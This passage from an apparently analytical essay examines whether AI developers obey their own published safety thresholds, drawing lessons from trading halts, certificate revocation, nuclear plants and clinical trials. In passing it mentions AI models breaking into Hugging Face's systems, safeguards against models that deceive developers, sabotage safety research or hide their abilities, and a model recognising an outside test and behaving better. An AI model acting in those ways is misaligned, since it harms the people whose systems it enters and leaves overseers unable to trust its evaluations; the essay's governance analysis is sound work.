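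OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the standard. But it paused some advanced training for two weeks after the break-in, and in early August it announced that Astra might have reached Critical. The allegation is therefore plausible but unproven. Confirming such a case would require evidence of what the company knew and when, which outsiders rarely have.

### How OpenAI read its own framework

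The best-documented dispute over interpretation began with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI announced in the model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it was treating a launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time and "activating the associated safeguards". A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

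OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment at this level, to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it required the extra safeguards only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

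Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the best results in the world on tests of completing tasks independently. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

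OpenAI treated uncertainty in two different ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but it applied the High safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but there it relied on substitute tests and concluded that the additional safeguards weren't required. Under the more cautious standard, it would have needed much stronger evidence to omit them. A registry entry with a "standard of evidence" field would have settled in advance which standard applied.

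The models that later broke into Hugging Face worked independently for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. This doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong in February, because the July models were newer and stronger.

California's Department of Justice wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed, although the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in November. The allegation therefore remains untested, and the main open question is whether a company can defend itself under SB 53 by pointing out that its own rule was badly written.

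### Exceptions and rewrites

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. Fortune reported then that the clause meant the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model, though it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". No company appears to have publicly invoked such a clause so far.

The closest thing to an actual exception comes from xAI. In August 2025, the company published a 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

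xAI could have written an exception for coding models into the rule a week earlier. The exception is also hard to justify on safety grounds. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is greater with a model that carries out tasks than with one used only for conversation. MASK may be a poor measure of that danger, but then xAI needed a better test for its coding model rather than an exemption. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

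Rewriting a condition is the easiest failure to document because both versions are usually public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, notes that an early draft of xAI's framework set limits on hacking ability. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those limits, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI broke no promise because the limits were only in a draft, but anyone who had relied on the draft would have been misled.

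Google DeepMind made several of its conditions vaguer between the second and third versions of its framework. One threshold had referred to AI substantially accelerating AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates". The company had also promised to update its safety cases, but now says it "may" do so if it considers this necessary.

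In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. The standard already didn't require defending against highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. According to Anthropic, an amended footnote extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The company recorded this change, and it later recorded dropping its promise to pause. SaferAI found no comparable explanation for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Without one, readers can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is avoiding a burden.

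Rewriting is also legally the safest of the five for a company. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a material change, but doesn't prevent it from weakening the rule.

### What Anthropic found when it checked itself

The most useful account of a company missing its own requirements is Anthropic's. In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company reviewed its compliance and publicly reported four shortfalls.

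Anthropic finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It also replaced an autonomy test named in its policy without amending the policy, though the text could be read as requiring an amendment. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, meaning techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one area weren't designed to establish a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin intended to give warning before a larger model became dangerous. Anthropic had no technique for predicting such a margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

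Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is plausible for the three days, but the weak elicitation was more serious. If a test underestimates a model, the model can cross a threshold without the company ever learning that it should have acted. Anthropic had disclosed these limitations in an internal report and thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

The company then extended the policy's interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that this would avoid rushed and poorer tests. In the revised policy, it also noted the problem with the buffer. It concluded that its policies needed to be more flexible and that it needed a better way to track compliance.

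Rushed tests are a real problem, but doubling the interval was more than a three-day delay required, since a two-week grace period would have solved it. The missing buffer is a better reason to change a rule, because Anthropic couldn't have complied. If a company misses a deadline it could have met, the registry entry should usually stay as it is. If nobody can make the required measurement, the company should replace it with one that works.

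By disclosing the late evaluations, which outsiders would probably never have discovered, Anthropic also made itself look worse than a company that kept quiet about similar lapses. Readers of a registry should therefore be more suspicious of a company that never reports a missed deadline than of one that occasionally does.

### What the scorecards measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to compare companies' promises more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the US government, beginning in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each question if the researchers found enough evidence for a yes in material it had published by the end of 2024.

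The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple signed only in July 2024 and so had less than six months to produce evidence. Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but didn't publish it, which would be understandable for security measures. Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments. They recommend that companies report within, say, six months on what they have done about each one.

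SaferAI graded the promises in twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases like "we may consider". The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the available improvement requires no new ideas.

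These scores depend on judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI graded predates the 2026 rewrite. More importantly for a registry, a company could score well by promising to set thresholds and then set them so high that no model would ever reach them.

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. No company scored above C+ overall. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B− and OpenAI a C+, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which had published none, failed. The experts criticised four leading companies for weakening their promises to pause. Cumming (2025) reports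 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the previous edition had already found that practice fell short of public commitments.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. This severely limits a study of whether companies keep their word.

None of the three studies shows how often a company acts when one of its stopping conditions is met. To find out, a researcher would need a list of every time a condition was met, including the times no outsider noticed, and no such list exists.

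### When does obeying a trigger pay?

Suppose a company faces a penalty for ignoring a trigger only if someone finds out. Let p be the probability of discovery, L the company's loss if that happens, and C the cost of suspending the service. On money alone, the company gains by obeying when

p × L > C.

If a ten-day suspension costs a company $500 million and the probability of being caught skipping it is 50%, the loss from being caught has to exceed $1 billion for suspending to be the cheaper choice. If the probability is only 10%, the loss has to exceed $5 billion.

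Most existing penalties are much smaller:

| Penalty | Maximum | What it punishes | Costliest suspension it would make worthwhile, if discovery is 50% likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Breaking the company's own published framework, among other things | $500,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Similar failures | $500,000, then $1.5 million |
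| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the Act's duties or refusing a request from the Commission | 1.5% of annual turnover for a large company |

If a suspension costs $50 million a day, California's maximum fine for a single violation would justify suspending the service for about 14 minutes. If each of the ten days counted as a separate violation, the fines would total $10 million, a hundredth of what the example requires.

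The European fine is large enough to matter because it rises with the company's turnover. Suppose a company earns all its revenue from the suspended service and suspension costs it nothing else. With a 50% chance of discovery, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would make suspending the service for up to about five and a half days less expensive than risking the fine, whatever the company's size. However, ignoring a trigger on the company's own published list isn't an offence in itself, although it might help the Commission show that the company had neglected its duties under the Act.

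Even the American penalties may not cover the most important promises. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document for Californian and European law. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for its safety decisions and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

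A company could therefore put entry 7 in its voluntary policy, where customers would see it, and leave it out of the document the state enforces. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance, which gives some protection against a company that lies about following its policy. To attach a penalty to a registry, a legislature would have to name the registry as an enforceable document.

Legislators could also raise the fines. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now wants it strengthened, so it might not object in principle. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. A fine that grows with revenue, like the European one, would partly avoid that problem.

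The calculation leaves out several reasons to obey a trigger. Leaving a dangerous service online can lead to lawsuits, even if nobody discovers that the company ignored a trigger. If the company in the example expected to pay $300 million for the harm caused by staying online, the loss on discovery would have to exceed only $400 million to deter it. Companies also care about their reputation and their staff, and several paused work in 2026 when no law required it. Fines therefore don't have to be the only incentive, but a trigger is most useful when the other reasons have failed.

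A provider could make its stated conditions more credible by agreeing to a larger penalty for breaking them. In the example, a suspension costs $50 million a day. Suppose that is roughly the provider's daily revenue, and its contracts promise customers a refund of a month's fees whenever it misses a published deadline. Each missed deadline that was discovered would then cost it about $1.5 billion. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss would be $750 million, more than the suspension costs. The refund would also give customers a good reason to look for breaches.

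But a larger penalty gives a company more reason not to measure. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's original policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. A company facing a $1.5 billion refund would also be under this pressure, so someone else has to check its measurements.

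### Auditors who need to be invited back

An auditor could compare the company's alerts with its count under entry 7 and check whether the assistant went offline on time. Few companies have promised anything like this. SaferAI gave seven of the twelve frameworks zero for internal audit. G42 scored highest for outside audit, with a promise of yearly checks that it follows its framework. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI graded also provided for an outside review roughly once a year, but the review would check only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

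Even a procedural audit would be valuable for a registry, because it could check whether the company acted within four hours of the third case. Such an audit would be much less valuable for a vague rule. As Gallagher points out, Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its legal compliance document because the document requires so little. The suggested remedy is to have an independent body write the standards, as happens with American accounting rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended SB 53's looser approach because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. This is a good argument against fixing thresholds in a statute, but not against prescribing which fields a registry entry must contain.

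Auditors also depend on the companies they audit for permission to see the records, and often for a fee and permission to publish. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, and that other companies disclose little about whether testers may publish freely. SaferAI gave all twelve frameworks a score of zero on promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Companies will tend to end up with auditors who find very little, because an auditor who reports a missed trigger may not get the next contract.

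Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports. This slightly reduces the company's control over who reviews it, though Anthropic still makes the initial choice. Under a stronger arrangement, companies would pay into a common fund, which a regulator would use to assign each company an auditor for a fixed term. The auditor would have the right to publish one of three findings for each registry entry: the company followed it, didn't follow it, or wouldn't let the auditor check.

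Many governments aren't ready to run such a scheme. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most weaker on verification and compliance than on setting up institutions. It recommends that countries coordinate their checks so outsiders can compare companies' commitments with the companies' actions and follow both over time.

### People inside the company

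An outside evaluator who works inside the company for several months can watch a trigger as it happens. An auditor who arrives in December has to reconstruct from records why staff cleared an alert in March, while an embedded evaluator could have asked them the same day. This would be especially useful for judgment triggers, where the reasons matter more than the count. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents that outsiders could hardly have found from published documents.

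OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. That would be too late for an internal trigger. Embedded evaluators should have access from the first day a model is in use, and the company should have to disclose publicly if it removes them. They may still become too friendly with the staff or hope for a job there, so it would be sensible to replace them every year or so.

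Employees see the most, so they are the most likely source of evidence that a company counted a third break-in and did not suspend its assistant. A registry would help them make claims that others can check, for example that entry 7 reached three break-ins on Tuesday and the assistant was still online on Wednesday. Such a report is much harder to dismiss than a general complaint that the company is careless about safety.

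Only two of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company investigates a report. The experts also found that several companies' behaviour didn't match their policies, and they criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Anthropic says that in February 2026 it added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might violate its policy. An employee who isn't sure whether three alerts amount to three cases could use it to ask.

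Whistleblowers are less help when a company never measures the condition, because then there may be no count for anyone to leak.

### Rehearsals and outside records

A drill tests whether a company can stop its service. Among the frameworks that SaferAI graded, NVIDIA's stands out for promising regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. For entry 7, a drill that took the assistant offline for 1% of customers for half an hour would cost about $10,000 in lost revenue, at $50 million a day. The company would announce the time, and affected customers could confirm that their requests failed and queued jobs stopped. Hospitals and emergency services would be included only if they had agreed.

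Drills would reveal a missing login or a cloud platform that takes six hours to respond, so a company could no longer excuse a failure to suspend its service by saying it was unable to. They wouldn't show that the company is willing to stop when $500 million is at stake.

An outside group could do the easiest check without the company's permission, by comparing lists of reported break-ins, outages and activation records. It could detect outages itself by sending the assistant a simple request every minute. Three break-ins in a week with no outage or activation record would suggest that the company had ignored entry 7. An outage without an activation record might be an ordinary technical fault, so the company should publish the cause of every outage.

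This works only for events that outsiders hear about. Suppose they have a 50% chance of learning of each break-in, independently of the others. If exactly three occur in a week, outsiders have only a one-in-eight chance of learning of all three. With that chance of discovery, the loss needed to make a $500 million suspension worthwhile rises from $1 billion to $4 billion.

The odds improve if the company stays online and the break-ins continue. After six break-ins in the same week, outsiders would have about a 66% chance of knowing about at least three. But victims may not know whose assistant was responsible, as Hugging Face didn't in July, and state officials can't publish the incident reports that would tell them. A company could make matching far more reliable by publishing its weekly count for each entry, including weeks with a count of zero. To hide a breach, it would then have to publish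 a false number, which employees and auditors could expose much more easily than silence.

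## What have published stopping rules done in other fields?

Published stopping rules have worked well in some fields and badly in others. American stock exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, as their rules required. China had earlier dropped a similar rule within days of introducing it. Browser makers stopped accepting new certificates from a large issuer that had repeatedly broken the rules. US nuclear plants must shut down on timetables written into their licences if they can't meet certain safety conditions. Medical researchers publish their trial plans in advance, but most trials in one well-known check departed from theirs.

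### Trading halts in the United States

A stock-market circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set amount in one day. The American rule compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies' shares, with its level at the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
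| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, approved these thresholds as a pilot in 2012. It made them permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022).

The exchanges carry out the halt, but a different company calculates the index. It runs separate calculations in New Jersey, Chicago and London and checks that the results match. Share prices are public, so outsiders would quickly notice a false figure. The exchanges' own *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) still called the index a single point of failure because no independent company kept a backup. The index company said it intended to arrange one.

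The 7% threshold halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March the index crossed it one second after the market opened. Trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped promptly each time. The halts also covered about 900,000 series of options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price). A few of these kept trading, even though the halt was automatic and the industry had rehearsed it for years. About 5,000 late options trades had to be cancelled, according to the SEC.

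Nobody had to decide on the day whether the fall was serious enough. Perez describes a case in which people did have to decide for themselves whether to intervene. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston, and for more than twenty minutes riders passed a marked stop button without pressing it, though any of them was allowed to. He died ten days later.

The halts followed the rule, but it is less clear that they calmed the market. The exchanges concluded that they did, because prices became steadier afterwards. The SEC found this evidence inconclusive because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, leaving almost no earlier trading for comparison, and prices usually become steadier after the first part of the day. The SEC was more confident that the halts had done no harm.

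*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen furthest. It concluded that the halts helped on balance. That conclusion rests on four halts within ten days of the same crisis, which are too few to settle the question.

### Why the American thresholds kept changing

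The first American rule, from 1988, halted stock trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points, and again at 400, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. Share prices rose so much that by 1996 the same point falls were equal to only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but in October 1997 the index reached both in one day, with a total fall of about 7%. The industry thought this too small to justify closing the market, and the exchanges switched to percentages.

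Entry 7 has the same weakness. If the assistant handles 100,000 jobs a day, three break-ins a week is one for every 233,000 jobs. If the business grows tenfold, the same count is one for every 2.3 million, so the provider would have to suspend a much safer assistant. A rate per million jobs would avoid this but would let the number of victims grow with the business. The provider could publish both a rate and a maximum count.

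The exchanges also had to correct the percentages. In 1998 they set the thresholds at 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010 the market fell about 9% and recovered within minutes, without reaching any of them. The present thresholds date from 2012.

The permanent rule requires the exchanges to report to the SEC within six months of any halt and to review the rule after any fall of more than 5%, even if trading never stopped. Certain trading firms must also take part in a yearly test and disclose any halt message their systems couldn't process. A registry could adopt all of these requirements, especially the review of near misses, which would give a provider some evidence about its threshold before the first suspension.

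### China and the rush to sell

China's stock market circuit breaker took effect in January 2016. A rise or fall of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% at 13:12. Trading resumed at 13:27, but six minutes later the index was down 7% and the market closed. *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), from Hong Kong's stock exchange operator HKEX, is a good model for an activation record because it gave the cause of the first halt, the rule, and the start and end times in a few lines.

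On 7 January the market closed again less than half an hour after opening. Traders had only about a minute between that day's two halts.

On 5 January the regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, said that the rule had helped somewhat to cool the market and that investors needed time to adapt, according to Science and Technology Daily. Two days later the regulator suspended the rule. Deng still denied that it was the main cause of the slump, but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

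Critics blamed a "magnet effect". As prices approach the limit, people who fear being unable to sell for the rest of the day sell at once, which pushes prices to the limit sooner. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) examined more than 30 million observations of trading around China's four halts. After allowing for the fact that falling prices often keep falling, it found that prices tended to fall further as a limit approached, and that the effect was stronger before the full-day closure than before the 15-minute halt.

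Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reached a similar result with a mathematical model of a market. In the model, prices swing more as they approach the limit that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely. Their data supported this prediction.

The American evidence suggests the opposite. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group whose members have an interest in the answer, found that traders held back just before the March 2020 halts. The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect, partly because the index fell as far as 12.18% on 16 March without being drawn to the 13% threshold. That is fairly weak evidence, since it comes from one day. But traders plausibly panic less about a 15-minute break than about losing the rest of the day, and in the United States only a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

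China's thresholds were also too low and too close together for such a volatile market. *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a review from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute, reports that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. In the United States, the S&P 500 had fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962. The rule was only one cause of the slump. A ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire, and investors expected them to sell.

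An AI registry could also cause a rush. Suppose the provider shows a live count for entry 7, and it reaches two. Customers with urgent work would submit it immediately, in case the assistant went offline. More jobs mean more chances of a break-in, so the third case would probably come sooner. Attackers would have the same reason to hurry. The provider could reduce the rush by publishing the count weekly and by letting customers keep a limited fallback during a suspension.

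### Website certificates and Entrust

Companies called certificate authorities issue website certificates under a public rulebook, the Baseline Requirements, which they write with browser makers. In 2024, the rulebook required them to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in the most serious cases, such as a stolen secret key, and within five days for most other faults, including violations of its technical requirements.

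Outsiders can find many of these faults themselves. Certificates appear in public Certificate Transparency logs, and anyone can run software that checks them against the rules. Issuers also have to explain their mistakes, including late revocations, in a public forum where outsiders question them.

Browser makers enforce the rules. If Chrome stops trusting an issuer, visitors to websites that use that issuer's certificates see a security warning. The warning scares away customers, so hardly any business will buy from that issuer. Google had already used this penalty in 2018 against Symantec, then one of the largest issuers.

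In early 2024, outsiders questioned Entrust, another large issuer, about more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required piece of information. The omission was harmless, but Entrust kept issuing such certificates for a while after learning of the fault and missed the deadline for revoking many of them. In June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing several years of failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla then did the same for Firefox, and both cut-offs took effect in November.

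Entrust certificates issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, so Entrust lost future sales but websites had time to find another supplier. A regulator could similarly bar an AI provider from taking new customers if it ignored a trigger. This would not help against a model that is currently dangerous, but it would be a good penalty for a missed deadline.

Strict deadlines can still hurt customers. In July 2024, the certificate issuer DigiCert found that it had left out an underscore when checking who controlled certain websites, and it had 24 hours to revoke about 83,000 certificates. Some operators of critical services couldn't replace theirs in time. One customer, which runs health-benefit accounts, obtained a temporary court order against the revocation, and DigiCert gave some customers several more days. The deadline had been public for years, but not all customers had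 prepared for it. A hospital that reads entry 7 but never tests its fallback would be in the same position.

### Nuclear reactors

US reactor licences contain "limiting conditions for operation", which set the minimum equipment and performance needed to run the plant safely. If a plant no longer meets a condition, the operator must shut the reactor down or carry out the repair that the licence allows. The conditions and their time limits are public.

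A common reactor design has two separate sets of emergency cooling pumps. Under the standard conditions for that design, if one set fails and the other can still provide full cooling, the operator has 72 hours to repair the failed set. If the repair takes longer, the operator must stop the nuclear chain reaction within the next six hours. The time limit reflects a judgment that running without a spare is an acceptable risk for three days but not for a month.

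The standard conditions also cover combinations of failures that nobody planned for. If a condition is not met and the list provides no suitable response, the operator must begin preparing to shut down within one hour and stop the chain reaction within seven hours. An AI registry could have a similar default, requiring the provider to start taking the service offline if two safeguards failed together and no entry covered the combination.

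At nuclear plants, the operator's staff take most of the measurements, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors there who can enter the control room and read the records. An operator must notify the NRC within four hours of starting a shutdown that its licence requires, and submit a written report within 60 days. The operator must also report any period when it ran the plant in violation of a condition. The NRC publishes these reports, so the public has a nearly complete record of when the conditions were triggered.

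The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can let a plant exceed a time limit, for example when an immediate shutdown would create more risk than a short delay. It makes these exceptions publicly, which is better than letting the operator exempt itself.

Inspectors can do little to enforce a stopping rule when nobody detects the fault. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio wasn't allowed to run with any leak through the wall of its reactor cooling system. In March 2002, workers found that leaking coolant, which contains acid, had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid down to a thin inner lining. The leak had lasted for years without forcing a shutdown because nobody had identified it.

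The NRC had also considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced this decision, so even an independent enforcer can be too sympathetic to the company it regulates. The NRC fined the owner $5.45 million in 2005.

### Clinical trials

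Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial publicly before enrolling the first patient. The registration is mainly a plan, and it names the outcomes the researchers will measure, such as deaths within a year.

Researchers who don't specify their outcomes in advance can choose them after seeing the results. Suppose a useless drug is tested on 20 independent outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researchers report only that outcome, the drug looks effective.

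The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, checked whether clinical trials reported their planned outcomes. For about six weeks from October 2015, the team compared every new trial in five leading journals with its registration or earlier protocol. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their main planned outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without declaring them.

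The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, typically after about three months. Two of the five, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, published none. Editors at another journal objected that registry entries can be vague or out of date, which is a fair criticism of some comparisons. But researchers can correct a registry entry and use one sentence to explain a change, and most had not done so.

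American law also requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results within a year of finishing, with fines of more than $10,000 a day for missing the deadline. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials met the deadline. They found no sign that the government had ever imposed a fine.

Many large trials also have a true stopping rule. An independent committee reviews the results during the trial and recommends ending it if the harm or benefit crosses a limit set beforehand. The researchers usually don't see these results, so their hopes for the drug can't influence how the results are interpreted. A provider could have a similar committee count the cases under entry 7.

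### What separates the rules that held

| Field | Who measures | Who enforces | Has anyone used the penalty? | How well people followed the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US trading halts | An index company, from public prices | Exchanges, under the SEC | Not needed in 2020, because the halts were automatic | All four halts happened on time |
| China's trading halts | An index company, from public prices | Exchanges, under the regulator | Not needed, for the same reason | The halts happened, but the regulator dropped the rule |
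| Website certificates | Issuers, and anyone who checks the logs | Browser makers | Yes, against Symantec and Entrust | Issuers sometimes revoked late, and some lost browsers' trust |
| Reactors | Operators, with inspectors on site | The NRC | Yes, after Davis-Besse | Operators report known violations, but one leak went unrecognised for years |
| Clinical trials | Researchers | Journals and the US government | No fines by 2020 | 58 of 67 trials had discrepancies |

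An indicator that outsiders can see helps a great deal, but it isn't enough. Anyone could check Entrust's certificates or compare a trial with its registration. Browser makers acted on what outsiders found, but most of the COMPare letters to journals led to nothing. Journals have a reason not to publish corrections, because doing so admits that their own editors missed something, whereas browser makers had little to lose by dropping Entrust.

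People also have to believe that the penalty will be imposed. Issuers had seen Google remove Symantec, but researchers who posted their results late had seen nobody fined. In the earlier test of whether obeying a trigger is worthwhile, p × L > C, a huge fine that officials never impose adds almost nothing to L.

Experience with reactors suggests that operators can take the measurements themselves if inspectors work beside them and the law requires reports. But compliance is only useful if the threshold is sensible. China's exchanges carried out their stopping rule faithfully, and it may have made the selling worse.

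### Where AI services differ

Traders can see a stock index fall for themselves, but AI providers make most of the measurements relevant to suspending their services. AI services are therefore more like nuclear reactors than stock markets, except that no law puts government inspectors inside AI companies. Perez's proposal would partly fill this gap by giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators a legal right to see the evidence on which a decision to stop must rest.

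Outsiders could measure some faults without the provider's help. A university might open ordinary accounts, give the assistant 1,000 jobs a day with decoy computer systems within reach, and publish how often it tried to break in. Anyone could repeat the test, and a provider could promise to suspend the service above a certain rate. But if the assistant tries to break in once in 100,000 jobs, the university would wait 100 days on average to see one case. The provider, or the model itself, might also recognise the test and behave better. Outside testing therefore suits common faults, such as flattery or wrong answers, much better than rare and dangerous ones.

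AI also lacks an enforcer like the browser makers. The cloud platforms that resell models could refuse to sell those of a provider that ignored its triggers, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in the developers whose models they sell. Providers can also reach customers through their own websites. Large buyers, particularly governments, may be better able to insist on compliance, since they can require it in contracts and switch providers.

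American trading halts cover every stock exchange at once, because traders would otherwise move to whichever one stayed open. Customers of a suspended AI assistant can likewise switch to a competitor's within minutes. Switching helps them if only the first assistant has the fault, but if both have it, the suspension mostly moves the danger to the competitor's assistant. A registry entry for a fault that other models may share should therefore require the provider to warn those models' developers.

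The exchanges had almost sixty years of price records to consult when they reviewed their thresholds, and they still changed them several times. AI providers have only a few years of incidents, from models that they replace every few months, so they should expect their first thresholds to be wrong. A provider could mark a new threshold as provisional and publish a review date, much as the SEC extended its pilot for a limited time. That threshold would stay in force until the provider published the review.
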